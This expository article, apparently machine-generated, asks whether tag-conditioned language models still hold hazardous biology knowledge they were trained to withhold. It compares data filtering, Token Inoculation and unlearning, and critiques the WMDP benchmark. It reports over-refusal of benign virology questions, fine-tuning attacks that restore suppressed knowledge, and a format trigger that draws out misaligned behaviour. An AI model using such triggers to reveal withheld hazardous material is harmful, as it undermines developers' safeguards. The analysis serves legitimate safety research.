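# Testing whether a tag-conditioned language model still holds the knowledge it was trained to withhold

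## What are filtered and tag-conditioned models, and what would it mean for one to know something?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its answers about the world depend mostly on the text its developer trained it on, which can include material the developer wants to keep out of those answers. For instance, papers on dual-use virology describe work that helps vaccine researchers but might also help someone build a weapon. The developer can delete such material before training begins, or leave it in and mark it with a special symbol, called a tag, so that the model learns to produce it only where the tag appears.

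A filtered model and a tag-conditioned model can get the same virology question wrong for different reasons. The answer was never in the filtered model's training data. The tag-conditioned model was trained on a paper containing the answer, but the paper carried a tag that the question lacks. Someone who supplies the tag, or trains the tag-conditioned model a little further, may get the answer out of it, but neither method would work on the filtered model. Knowing how developers build these models, and what it could mean for one to know something, helps in judging whether any test can tell the two cases apart.

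### Training, filtering, tagging and unlearning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that each token in a huge corpus becomes more probable given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Fine-tuning comes next and makes the same kind of adjustment using a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers a question or refuses to.

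To make a filtered model, a developer uses a classifier or a keyword rule to flag unwanted text, removes that text from the corpus before pretraining, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A filter can remove whole documents or, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), single tokens. That paper also shows that filtered models can still tell text in the removed domain from other text. So a filtered model may recognise that a question is about virology but be unable to answer it.

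A tag-conditioned model trains on the flagged content with the tag attached, as in the system of Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, which marks hazardous biology and leaves the tag out when the model serves the public. An unlearned model also trains on the flagged content, but with no tag, and the developer alters it afterwards to suppress what it learned. Two unlearning methods come up again and again in this literature:

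- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced under the name CUT, pushes the model's internal activations off course on hazardous text and holds them near their original values on benign text.
- Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains small add-on weights that reroute the activations harmful text produces, so that they point at right angles to where they pointed before.

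Both methods need a "forget" set of texts to suppress and a "retain" set to protect. They start from a model that has already learned the material, and whether they remove it or only block access to it is an empirical question. The natural comparison for all these models is an unfiltered baseline, which is an otherwise identical model trained on the whole corpus with no tag and no suppression.

### Where tagging came from

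Tagging descends from conditional training. Researchers in controllable text generation had been attaching control tokens to documents since at least 2017. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the technique to unwanted content in pretraining data. They cut each document into segments (sentences, or lines of code) and had an automatic scorer rate each one. They put a "good" token before each segment that scored at or above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained the model on all the segments and their tokens. When the model is used, the developer supplies the good token, and the model continues as it would continue text that had scored well.

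The contrast with filtering is clearest in the training objectives, the quantities that training is meant to maximize. Here p(x) is the probability the model gives to a document x, made up of segments x_1 to x_n with control tokens c_1 to c_n.

- Ordinary pretraining: log p(x)
- Filtering: log p(x) if the document's average score is above t, and 0 otherwise
- Conditional training: log p(c_1, x_1, …, c_n, x_n)

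Filtering keeps a flagged document from affecting the model's weights. Conditional training uses the same document in full, and its objective rewards the model for accurately predicting the bad segments that follow a bad token, with no reward for being ignorant of them.

Korbak and colleagues argued that a model should learn from undesirable text without imitating it, because discarding the text reduces capability. Their results gave the argument some support. With 124-million-parameter models trained on 3.32 billion tokens, conditional training cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also suppressed unwanted output well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced capability more than any other method they tried.

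Those tasks were avoiding offensive language, not leaking personal information, and writing Python in the approved style. They measure what a model tends to produce, not whether it has a given fact, so the experiments do not settle what a conditioned model retains. The adversarial testing in the same paper does not settle it either, because the rate of unwanted output kept rising over ten rounds of hostile prompting, with no clear plateau, for every objective the paper studied, including filtering.

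Low scores on prompts without a control token are also hard to interpret. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later text covering the same experiments, conjectures that conditional training's small capability penalty arises because the model has only seen tagged text, so untagged text is unfamiliar to it. If so, a low score on untagged prompts may partly reflect the unfamiliar format, and need not mean that the model is withholding knowledge or lacks it.

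Later designs mostly avoid this problem by tagging only the bad material. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the input's length, and never in safe ones. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model is therefore trained on plenty of untagged text. When the model generates text, the decoding procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning token.

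### The Deep Ignorance models

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public comparison of filtered and unfiltered models. It was a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), uses the same filters and removes the same shares of data.

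Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trains on 550 billion tokens: 500 billion in the main pretraining phase and 50 billion in a final phase called annealing, which gives extra weight to instructional and specialist text. The models have no instruction fine-tuning, so they are suited to answering single questions rather than working as chatbots. They are weak by commercial standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline only until it reached 50% accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering.

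The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of roughly 6,000 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on biothreat-related subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the corpus. The rest go to a small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. Developing and running the full pipeline adds less than 1% to the computation of a training run. The developer can also skip the classifier and reject every document with two or more blocklist terms, and the released models differ mainly in where this stricter filter was applied.

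| Model | Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Release name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0% | 0% | unfiltered |
| Strong filter | Blocklist alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% | e2e-strong-filter |
| Weak filter | Blocklist alone in pretraining, both stages in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal |
| Extra-weak filter | Both stages in both phases, with a laxer classifier | 0.94% | 2.02% | e2e-extra-weak-filter |

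The filter names are misleading. The "weak filter" in the paper's main results is as strict as the strong one throughout pretraining, and it is not the release called e2e-weak-filter, which applies both stages from beginning to end. The blocklist is also imprecise. In annealing it flags 9.36% of documents, and the classifier then clears nearly half of those as harmless.

The suite is valuable because its models are closely matched. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language post about the work, points out that the models share their size and training settings and differ only in the data, so a difference in scores can count as an effect of the filter. The match is very slightly imperfect because the filtered models train on some of their remaining text again to reach 550 billion tokens, but comparing them is still far better than comparing models from different developers.

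These models are an imperfect standard of ignorance for two reasons. The filter targets the subjects of one benchmark, because its blocklist comes from the collection of papers behind the benchmark's questions. Filtering the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model is ignorant of those subjects, since some relevant text will have slipped through and a model might work out a few of the answers from the general biology that remains.

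The suite also includes circuit-broken versions of the baseline and filtered models, but no tag-conditioned model. Comparing missing knowledge with withheld knowledge under equally controlled conditions requires training one first.

### Expressed and latent knowledge

A model's expressed knowledge is what it answers correctly under ordinary test conditions. In the opening example, neither model has expressed knowledge of the answer. Latent knowledge is information in the weights that some input or small change could bring out, whether or not the model normally shows it.

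Both notions are useful. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without removing them. Maini and colleagues saw something similar in behaviour. After safety training, all their models complied with almost no harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, compliance nearly quadrupled in the model with standard pretraining but rose only marginally in the one whose pretraining had included safety measures. Compliance doesn't establish knowledge, since a model can comply with a request and produce nonsense. But the example shows that models with equal test results can have quite different weights.

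"Some input or small change" is vague, so a usable definition has to specify who is trying to elicit the answer and with what resources. A model has latent knowledge of an answer, relative to a kind of access and a budget, if an evaluator with that access and budget can get the model to produce the answer without supplying it.

The verdict on the same set of weights can change with the kind of access a person has. A member of the public who uses a model through a company's servers can type questions and read replies. The developer can also insert the tag. Someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect activations and retrain the model. Lee and colleagues claim safety only against an adversary who sees outputs and token probabilities, not one who has the weights. That claim is reasonable, but it covers the model only when it is served in that way.

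The definition needs a budget because without one, every model would count as knowing everything. Given enough virology papers and computing time, an evaluator can teach virology to a model that knew none. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. EleutherAI reports that benchmark scores rose for all of them, including the filtered models, although the filtered ones stayed below the original baseline. Some of the knowledge a model shows after such fine-tuning comes from the fine-tuning itself. At the other extreme, a budget of zero removes the distinction between latent and expressed knowledge.

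The words "without supplying it" also exclude answers that a model reads from its prompt. When the evaluators put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered models scored nearly as well as the baseline. That result reflects reading comprehension, so it isn't evidence that the filter failed.

Under this definition, one successful procedure is enough to establish latent knowledge, provided it didn't teach the model that knowledge. A failure establishes much less, because a better procedure might succeed within the same budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own attacks, which they say give only a lower bound on the worst case.

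### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale can measure weight precisely and still be a poor measure of health. Similarly, an exam may be a good measure of the knowledge a model expresses, but its users may wrongly report the result as a measure of all the knowledge the model has.

Li and colleagues take roughly that step when they write that models with a low score on their benchmark "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This is a fair inference for an ordinary model, which has no training that would make it do worse than it can, but a much weaker one for a model trained to hold back. Because the score alone is not enough to support the inference for such a model, the case for unlearning also needs attempts to recover the suppressed knowledge. Their paper reports such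 attempts, using probes of the model's activations and adversarial prompts.

An examiner who leaves out the tag and sees the model fail can wrongly conclude that the knowledge is absent. This error matters most for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because EleutherAI and others have found that safeguards which only suppress knowledge are easy to remove from a published model.

A test can also indicate knowledge that a model lacks. In a multiple-choice exam, a model may find the right option from clues in the wording, which is why O'Brien and colleagues distinguish "genuine knowledge" from test-taking heuristics and rebuilt their exam accordingly. Fine-tuning can produce the same error by teaching the model the answers. A developer may then abandon a filter that worked, or add safeguards against knowledge the model never had.

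A larger budget uncovers more withheld knowledge but also teaches the model more, so it lowers the risk of missing knowledge the model held and raises the risk of counting knowledge it just learned. Running the same procedure on a filtered model helps separate the two effects. Suppose a tag-conditioned model and a filtered model both score 25% on a four-option exam, the score expected from guessing. After the same light training, the tag-conditioned model scores 60% and the filtered model 30%. The filtered model's five-point gain estimates how much the procedure adds for a model that never had the data. The remaining thirty-point gap is evidence that the tag-conditioned model already held some of the knowledge.

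## Why can a tag-conditioned model score as low as a model that never saw the data?

A language model has no single probability for an answer. It has a probability given all the text that comes before the answer, and a tag is part of that text. For any virology question, a tag-conditioned model therefore has two probabilities that matter here:

- p(answer | question, tag)
- p(answer | question, no tag)

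Training can raise p(answer | question, tag) and lower p(answer | question, no tag), even though the same weights produce both. An ordinary exam leaves out the tag, so it samples only from the second distribution. If the answer's probability there is low, the model fails the exam, however high the probability is with the tag. A model that never saw the data also fails, because it gives the answer a low probability with or without the tag.

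One set of weights can learn to answer a question when the tag is present and refuse when it is absent, because using the tag reduces the training loss. Suppose a developer trains a model on the same question twice, once with the tag and then the answer, and once with no tag and then a refusal. A model that ignored the tag could do no better than give each response a probability of one half. Its average loss (the negative log-probability of the training text) would be ln 2, or about 0.69, at the point where the two responses diverge. A model that uses the tag can predict both responses almost perfectly and bring that loss close to zero.

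An exam without the tag is a reasonable way to estimate what people who lack the tag will get if they ask similar questions in a similar format. A high score would show that tagging had failed to restrict access to the knowledge. But a low score is compatible with any value of p(answer | question, tag), so it can't distinguish a tag-conditioned model from one that never saw the data.

### Token Inoculation, step by step

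Token Inoculation, the method of Lee and colleagues, shows how large the gap between the two probabilities can be. It adapts a fine-tuning technique for suppressing unwanted traits that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The developer puts an instruction asking for the trait before the training examples, then leaves it out when using the model. In a toy case, every training response is in Spanish and capital letters. If the training instruction is to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is gone.

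Lee and colleagues replaced the instruction with a special token and applied the method to hazardous biology. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned. The procedure has five steps.

1. Score each sentence for hazard. The researchers took 5,000 documents from the biology "forget" corpus that accompanies WMDP. They collected sentences with laboratory-manipulation keywords and sentences with clinical keywords, converted both groups to vectors, and drew a line from the average clinical vector to the average manipulation vector. A sentence's hazard score is the cosine similarity between its own vector and that line.
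2. Put the tag in front of every sentence that scores above 0.15. At that threshold, 40.5% of the sentences carry it.
3. Continue pretraining on these documents, mixed with 10,000 general ones. The loss skips the positions that hold the tag, so the model doesn't learn to write the tag itself.
4. Fine-tune on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, with the tag directly before each answer. Add 500 of the same questions with no tag and a refusal in place of the answer, along with 7,089 harmless examples.
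5. Serve the model without the tag.

When the researchers skipped the marking in step 2 and only fine-tuned the model, it still got 36.9% of WMDP-Bio questions right, about twice the score of the full method. Marking only a quarter of the sentences also left accuracy on hazardous questions higher, while marking 86% of them reduced accuracy on benign virology.

Missed passages are a problem in related work too. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples for a version of inoculation prompting. The unwanted trait came back under ordinary prompts when they labelled examples of it as safe, but labelling safe examples as unsafe did little harm. Similarly, training on an untagged hazardous passage directly raises p(answer | question, no tag).

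### A score below guessing

After the full procedure, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs. On MMLU, a general exam that covers dozens of subjects, its accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. (The MMLU figure is a weighted average over biology, virology and subjects outside science and mathematics.)

The model's score of 17.9% is too low to be explained by ignorance. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions, so guessing on every question would score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The model scored almost six standard deviations below that. To do so badly, it must either avoid the correct options, which would require some knowledge of which they are, or often fail to pick an option. Lee and colleagues had trained the model to refuse, and the scoring program gives no credit for a refusal, so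 refusal is the obvious explanation.

Results from other methods in the same comparison fit this reading. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on the refusals but never on the tagged answers scored 1.9%, too low to be explained by guessing. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 22.9%, close to what guessing would produce.

However, a refusing model doesn't always score below 25%. Its refusals and correct answers can combine to give about the same score as guessing. Token Inoculation left the smaller Qwen2.5-7B with a score of 26.4%, down from 73.8% for the original model. If the trained model refused 64% of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as the original had, it would score about the same.

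A score below 25% also doesn't establish that the model has the knowledge, because a model without it can refuse too. The score shows only that the exam no longer measures the model's knowledge, so finding out what the model has learned requires a different test.

Lee and colleagues ran one and report it in an appendix. They trained three models in a chat format and gave each the WMDP-Bio questions with and without the tag. The Qwen figures differ from the 17.9% above because the format changed.

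| Model | Accuracy before Token Inoculation | Accuracy with the tag | Accuracy without the tag | Refusals without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 80.4% | 10.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 17.6% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% | 85.0% |

With the tag, all three models perform about as well as they did before the procedure. Nothing in the prompt supplies the answers, and the weights are the same with and without the tag. By the definition of latent knowledge given earlier, anyone who can insert the tag can therefore show that the models still hold the knowledge.

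Without the tag, the models got most of the questions they answered right. Qwen2.5-14B refused 86.3% of the questions and answered 13.7%. It got 10.1% of all the questions right, which is about 74% of those it answered. The same calculation gives 80% for Llama 3.1-8B and 66% for Phi-4-14B. A filtered model that guessed would get 25% of its answers right, however many questions it refused. The questions the models answered may be easier than the rest, so these percentages don't estimate how much the models know across the whole exam, but they are still far too high for models that don't know the subject.

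If the model had also scored low with the tag, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a tag brings out knowledge only in a model that has learned to respond to it, and only when it is in the right place in the prompt. In a further experiment with open-ended questions, the researchers put a Token Inoculation model and a refusal-trained model through an extra round of refusal training. Supplying the tag then raised the Token Inoculation model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 1.3% to 43.6% but left the other model at about 0.5%, even though both descend from the same original Qwen model, which knew a good deal of the material.

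### Does a model need the knowledge in order to refuse well?

Lee and colleagues argue that the retained knowledge is useful because it makes refusals more precise. A model that can represent the hazardous answer can base its refusal on the answer it would have given. If they are right, filtering the data would produce a model that refuses less precisely, and testers could treat precise refusals as a sign that a model still holds the knowledge.

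The simplest evidence is a comparison on 166 benign virology questions from MMLU. The model trained only to refuse refused 97, and the Token Inoculation model refused 33. Both were fine-tuned on the same refusal and harmless examples, but only the Token Inoculation model was also trained on the hazardous answers under the tag.

The researchers then varied the quality of that practice. Starting each time from the same continued-pretraining checkpoint, they fine-tuned models in which 30% to 100% of the tagged answers were correct, with five levels and five runs at each. They dropped one run because its refusal rates fell outside limits they had set, which left 24. For each run they computed refusal selectivity:

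selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses hazardous and other questions equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses only hazardous ones. Models that retained more accuracy under the tag tended to be more selective. The Spearman correlation, which compares the runs' rankings on the two measures, was a moderate 0.54.

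This supports the claim about knowledge less than it first appears to. The researchers randomized the share of correct training answers, but the correlation of 0.54 uses the accuracy they measured afterwards, which can differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the randomization. In a smaller open-ended version, they report the association with both measures, and it is weaker for the randomized share (0.52) than for measured accuracy (0.68).

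More importantly, every run began with a model that had already learned the biology. Training it on wrong answers under the tag teaches it to answer wrongly there, but doesn't necessarily remove what it knew. Similarly, the refusal-only model started with the same knowledge but refused almost three times as many benign questions. These experiments vary how much practice a model gets in giving the answers, and they include no model that never had the knowledge.

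In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse consumer health questions while answering general requests normally. On questions held out from this training, the model pretrained with a placeholder in place of medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, and did not refuse general requests notably more often. A model that received the medical tokens as input during pretraining, but was not trained to predict them, refused slightly less often than the baseline.

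Filtering whole documents worked badly because the resulting model refused general requests almost as often as health questions. So removing knowledge can help or hurt refusal training, depending on how the developer removes it.

Rathi and Radford propose that refusal training on a filtered model reduces to an easy task. The model only has to separate the kind of text it learned to predict from the kind it didn't, which it can do without knowing any medicine. But they also found that simple classifiers fitted to the filtered models' activations struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, both part of the filtered subject.

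That limit largely reconciles the two sets of results. The harmless requests in the medical experiment were general instructions with the medical ones removed, so the model only had to tell medical requests from non-medical ones. Lee and colleagues were separating hazardous virology from benign virology, where the questions overlap heavily. A filtered model may do well at the first task and badly at the second. Nobody seems to have tested a filtered model on the second, so the claim that precise refusal needs knowledge remains plausible but unproven. But a model can refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about, so an evaluator can't infer from a refusal that the model has the knowledge.

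### Harmfulness tags from the start of pretraining

Lee and colleagues added their tag to finished models, whereas Maini and colleagues put their warning token into pretraining from the beginning. Maini and colleagues' experiments come closest to comparing tagging with filtering. The outcome was again the rate of compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which they call the attack success rate.

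Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against a model pretrained on ordinary data, and 43.8% of the time against one pretrained on only the safest data, which is a form of filtering. The rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags introduced only in fine-tuning, so the timing seems to matter a great deal.

Tagging explains only part of the difference between the filtered model's 43.8% attack success rate and the tagged model's 8%. The tagged model's data also included unsafe text rewritten in an educational style, examples of refusals, and moral education material. These additions alone, without tags, lowered the rate to 20.0%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Attack success also doesn't measure factual knowledge, which the rewritten texts were meant to preserve.

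O'Brien and colleagues later attacked models from this project with their own methods, which included fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples for five passes. On average, the safer model and its variants resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the baseline, and they were particularly vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. This is much less encouraging than the result after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but the fine-tuning here was also much more adversarial.

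O'Brien and colleagues describe the safer model as "filtered" and suggest that filtering may offer little lasting protection against behaviour that doesn't depend on precise information. They don't isolate the effect of the tags, so their result is only weak evidence about tagging. They also measured willingness to comply, not hazardous knowledge.

### When the format of a test acts as a tag

Any pattern in the training text that reliably accompanies a behaviour can act as a tag, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. The model can learn to produce the behaviour only when the pattern is present.

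Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied this effect in seven fine-tuning experiments. They call a behaviour "conditionalized" to a pattern if the model expresses it much more strongly with that pattern than across varied prompts that lack it. As a control, they trained models with a fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about honey or Venus, and then tested them without it. This alone noticeably weakened some learned trait in five of the experiments, had the opposite effect in one, and was inconclusive in one. Even the tokens that mark where a system prompt begins and ends could serve as a condition.

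Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation prompting works well, most of its effect comes from the meaning of the prompt rather than from the change in format between training and testing. Their experiments used only one training run for each data point. Still, their results give good reason to suspect that the format change causes part of any drop in performance without a tag.

This matters for Token Inoculation because its fine-tuning questions were multiple-choice, like the exam that followed. The model may have learned to refuse hazardous questions in general, or only those that look like exam items. The open-ended results don't show which it learned, because Lee and colleagues retrained the model on open-ended responses before that test.

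They say their experiments include the kind of control Riché and Warncke recommend, a version with no marking in pretraining. That control is only partial because it still uses the tag in fine-tuning, so it measures only what the marking adds. A closer match would put a tag before randomly chosen sentences and answers, and measure how far accuracy fell when the tag was absent.

The format of a prompt can also bring out a hidden behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless conversation. Training on insecure code alone is known to make such models give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. After training on the mixtures, the rate of such answers to plain questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the same questions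 came with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

The insecure examples had no trigger label, but prompts that looked like programming tasks were enough to elicit the behaviour. These experiments tested behaviour, and showing that hazardous knowledge responds to format in the same way would take further work. If it does, a question formatted like the scientific papers that carried the tag might draw out answers that an exam question doesn't, even without the tag.

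### The missing comparison

No known experiment trains a filtered model and a tag-conditioned model on the same corpus and compares what they know. Lee and colleagues compare their method with unlearning and refusal training, but not with a filtered model. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* comes close, applying inoculation prompting to three 6.9-billion-parameter models with different pretraining. The prompting reduced harmful generalization by almost the same amount in all three, from around 7% to below 1%, but the experiment again measured behaviour rather than knowledge.

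Token Inoculation has no filtered model, and it is also limited by its use of finished models. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 79.2% of the WMDP-Bio questions before it encountered the tag. The paper therefore shows that a developer can put existing knowledge behind a tag, but not what happens when a model sees a fact only in tagged text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this case.

In such a model, p(answer | question, no tag) would depend on how much of what it learned from tagged documents carries over to untagged questions. If much of it does, the model will pass an ordinary exam and the tag will have failed. If almost none does, and the developer adds no refusal training, the model will guess. It would then score about 25%, without refusing any questions or scoring suspiciously below chance, and its exam results would look the same as a filtered model's.

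## What does a multiple-choice hazard score measure?

A filtered model and a tag-conditioned model could get the same score even on a perfect exam. Most of these comparisons use WMDP, which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. It is far from perfect, because a model can do fairly well on its biology part without knowing much biology.

WMDP is old by the standards of this field, but researchers still rely on it. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and uses accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to measure how much a model has forgotten.

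### How Li and colleagues built WMDP

The benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions an attacker might encounter at those steps. The biology questions cover subjects such as the history of biological weapons, the laboratory reconstruction of viruses, and the use of viruses to carry genes into cells. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

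Because a public exam on how to make weapons would help people make them, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it, or forms one component of it. A cyberweapon, for instance, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question might cover only one of these. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped check the benchmark against American export controls.

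The questions are therefore fairly harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. They are useful if models that know the dangerous material usually also know the related material the questions cover, and if removing one tends to remove the other.

In the standard scoring method, the prompt contains a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer". A program compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to write out the answer or explain it, and a letter counts as its choice even if it is only slightly more probable than the other three.

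### Two inferences from one score

To judge how dangerous a model is from its WMDP score, a developer has to infer first that a model that picks the right options knows the facts, and then that a model that knows the facts can help someone do harm.

Li and colleagues are cautious about drawing the second inference from a high score, because a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. O'Brien and colleagues add that real assistance might depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools, which the benchmark doesn't test.

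Critics also object that the real obstacle for an attacker is getting materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. This seems a reasonable defence of testing knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much danger a given score represents.

The first inference matters more for comparing filtered and tag-conditioned models, because the comparison is about what the models know.

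### Passing the exam without reading the questions

Someone who always picks the longest option on WMDP-Bio gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Exam writers often make the correct option longer by adding the qualifications that make it strictly true, and a model trained on many exams could easily learn to choose the longest option.

O'Brien and colleagues, who reported the 46% figure, also gave three language models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout got 51.38%, and OLMo 2 32B got 50.12%. Memorisation of the benchmark probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was public.

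All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, which is 31.81% of the exam. If their successes had been independent, they would have had only about 179 correct answers in common. Many of the same questions were therefore easy for all three models, which is what we would expect if those questions contained clues.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. Some clues remain, because a question stayed in the subset if even one of the three models got it wrong. But the published scores imply that the three models' options-only accuracy on the remaining questions was about 27% to 34%, so the screening removed most of what these models could exploit.

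A model that knows no biology could still score about 49% by using clues in the wording. If it got all 405 exploitable questions right this way and guessed on the other 868, it would get about a quarter of those right, or 217, for a total of 622 out of 1,273.

That is close to the 50% that O'Brien and colleagues set as the target for their unfiltered baseline. The final baseline scored 52.79%. Nobody could tell from the overall score alone whether the baseline had learned a useful amount of biology or just how to take exams.

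Fortunately, the scores on the two groups of questions do distinguish these possibilities.

| Model | 405 exploitable questions | 868 Robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that uses clues and guesses | 100% | 25% |
| Unfiltered baseline | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The baseline scores well above chance on the Robust questions and misses more than a quarter of the exploitable ones, so it is clearly not the imaginary model. O'Brien and colleagues also tested six other open-weight models of similar size, and all scored at least 24 percentage points higher on the exploitable questions than on the Robust ones.

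### Do the clues replace knowledge or depend on it?

The 405 exploitable questions may measure some knowledge of biology as well as exam technique, because a model might need that knowledge to pick the right option without seeing the question.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' example questions asks what a particular enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option is the longest, so a model could choose it for its length. But that option also describes an enzyme copying a segmented RNA genome, which anyone who knows some virology will recognise as true of influenza. Two of the wrong options describe things that influenza doesn't do. From the options alone, a virologist could work out roughly what the question was and answer it.

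Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, studied this possibility on three general benchmarks, ARC (a science exam), MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning). They gave four open-weight models the options without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model significantly outperformed a rule that always gives the most common answer.

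To find out why, they first tested for memorisation by giving models the question with no options, with blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times. A model could then pick the right letter only if it had memorised it, and the models did hardly any better than the simple rule. Next, they asked models to judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models seem to have been comparing options and not just reacting to suspicious words in one of them.

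Finally, Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess the missing question and answer it. They examined 43 cases on ARC in which Llama 2 70B reached the correct option and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. They conclude that models can sometimes recover the question, but that this doesn't fully explain their success.

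Much of the baseline Deep Ignorance model's success on WMDP's 405 exploitable questions seems to have depended on text that the strong filter removed. The filter lowered accuracy on these questions by 24 percentage points, compared with less than 9 on the Robust questions. If the baseline had relied on rules such as "pick the longest option" for the exploitable questions, filtering out virology papers should have made little difference to its accuracy on them, because such rules work just as well without training on those papers.

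That doesn't show how the three larger models found the answers from the options alone, because the baseline and filtered models could read the questions and may have used them to answer. A direct test would give both the baseline and filtered models only the options. If the filtered models scored lower than the baseline models, success from the options alone would depend at least partly on the filtered knowledge.

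So the objection has some merit. Removing the exploitable questions excludes some that a model might answer through exam technique, but also some that it answers because it knows the subject. The three models used for screening are also much larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter models being tested, and the facts they could recognise without seeing the question may be the better-known ones. The Robust subset is a safer basis for claiming that a model knows something, but it may be too hard to show everything a small model knows.

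Other results suggest that scores can rise without the model learning the relevant facts. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology papers in WMDP's forget corpus to contain false information. They expected training on these documents to lower the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests, but it often raised them.

False biology shouldn't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and therefore better at exploiting clues. This is plausible, but one version of the rewriting deliberately kept common-knowledge biology, which might have taught the models some correct answers.

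O'Brien and colleagues also tried to raise the scores by perturbing the models' internal activations, using 32 held-out questions and 64 optimisation steps. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models with multiple-choice questions but failed without answer options. They again suspect the models were using a general technique for answering multiple-choice questions, since knowing the facts should have helped in both formats.

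### Subtracting the effect of guessing

A score of 30% on a four-option exam doesn't mean that a model knows 30% of the answers. Suppose it knows a share k of them and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If g is the chance of a correct guess, its expected accuracy a is:

a = k + (1 − k) × g

Rearranging this gives the usual correction for chance:

k = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With four options, g is 0.25, so a model that scores 25% gets a corrected score of 0, and a model that scores 100% gets 1.

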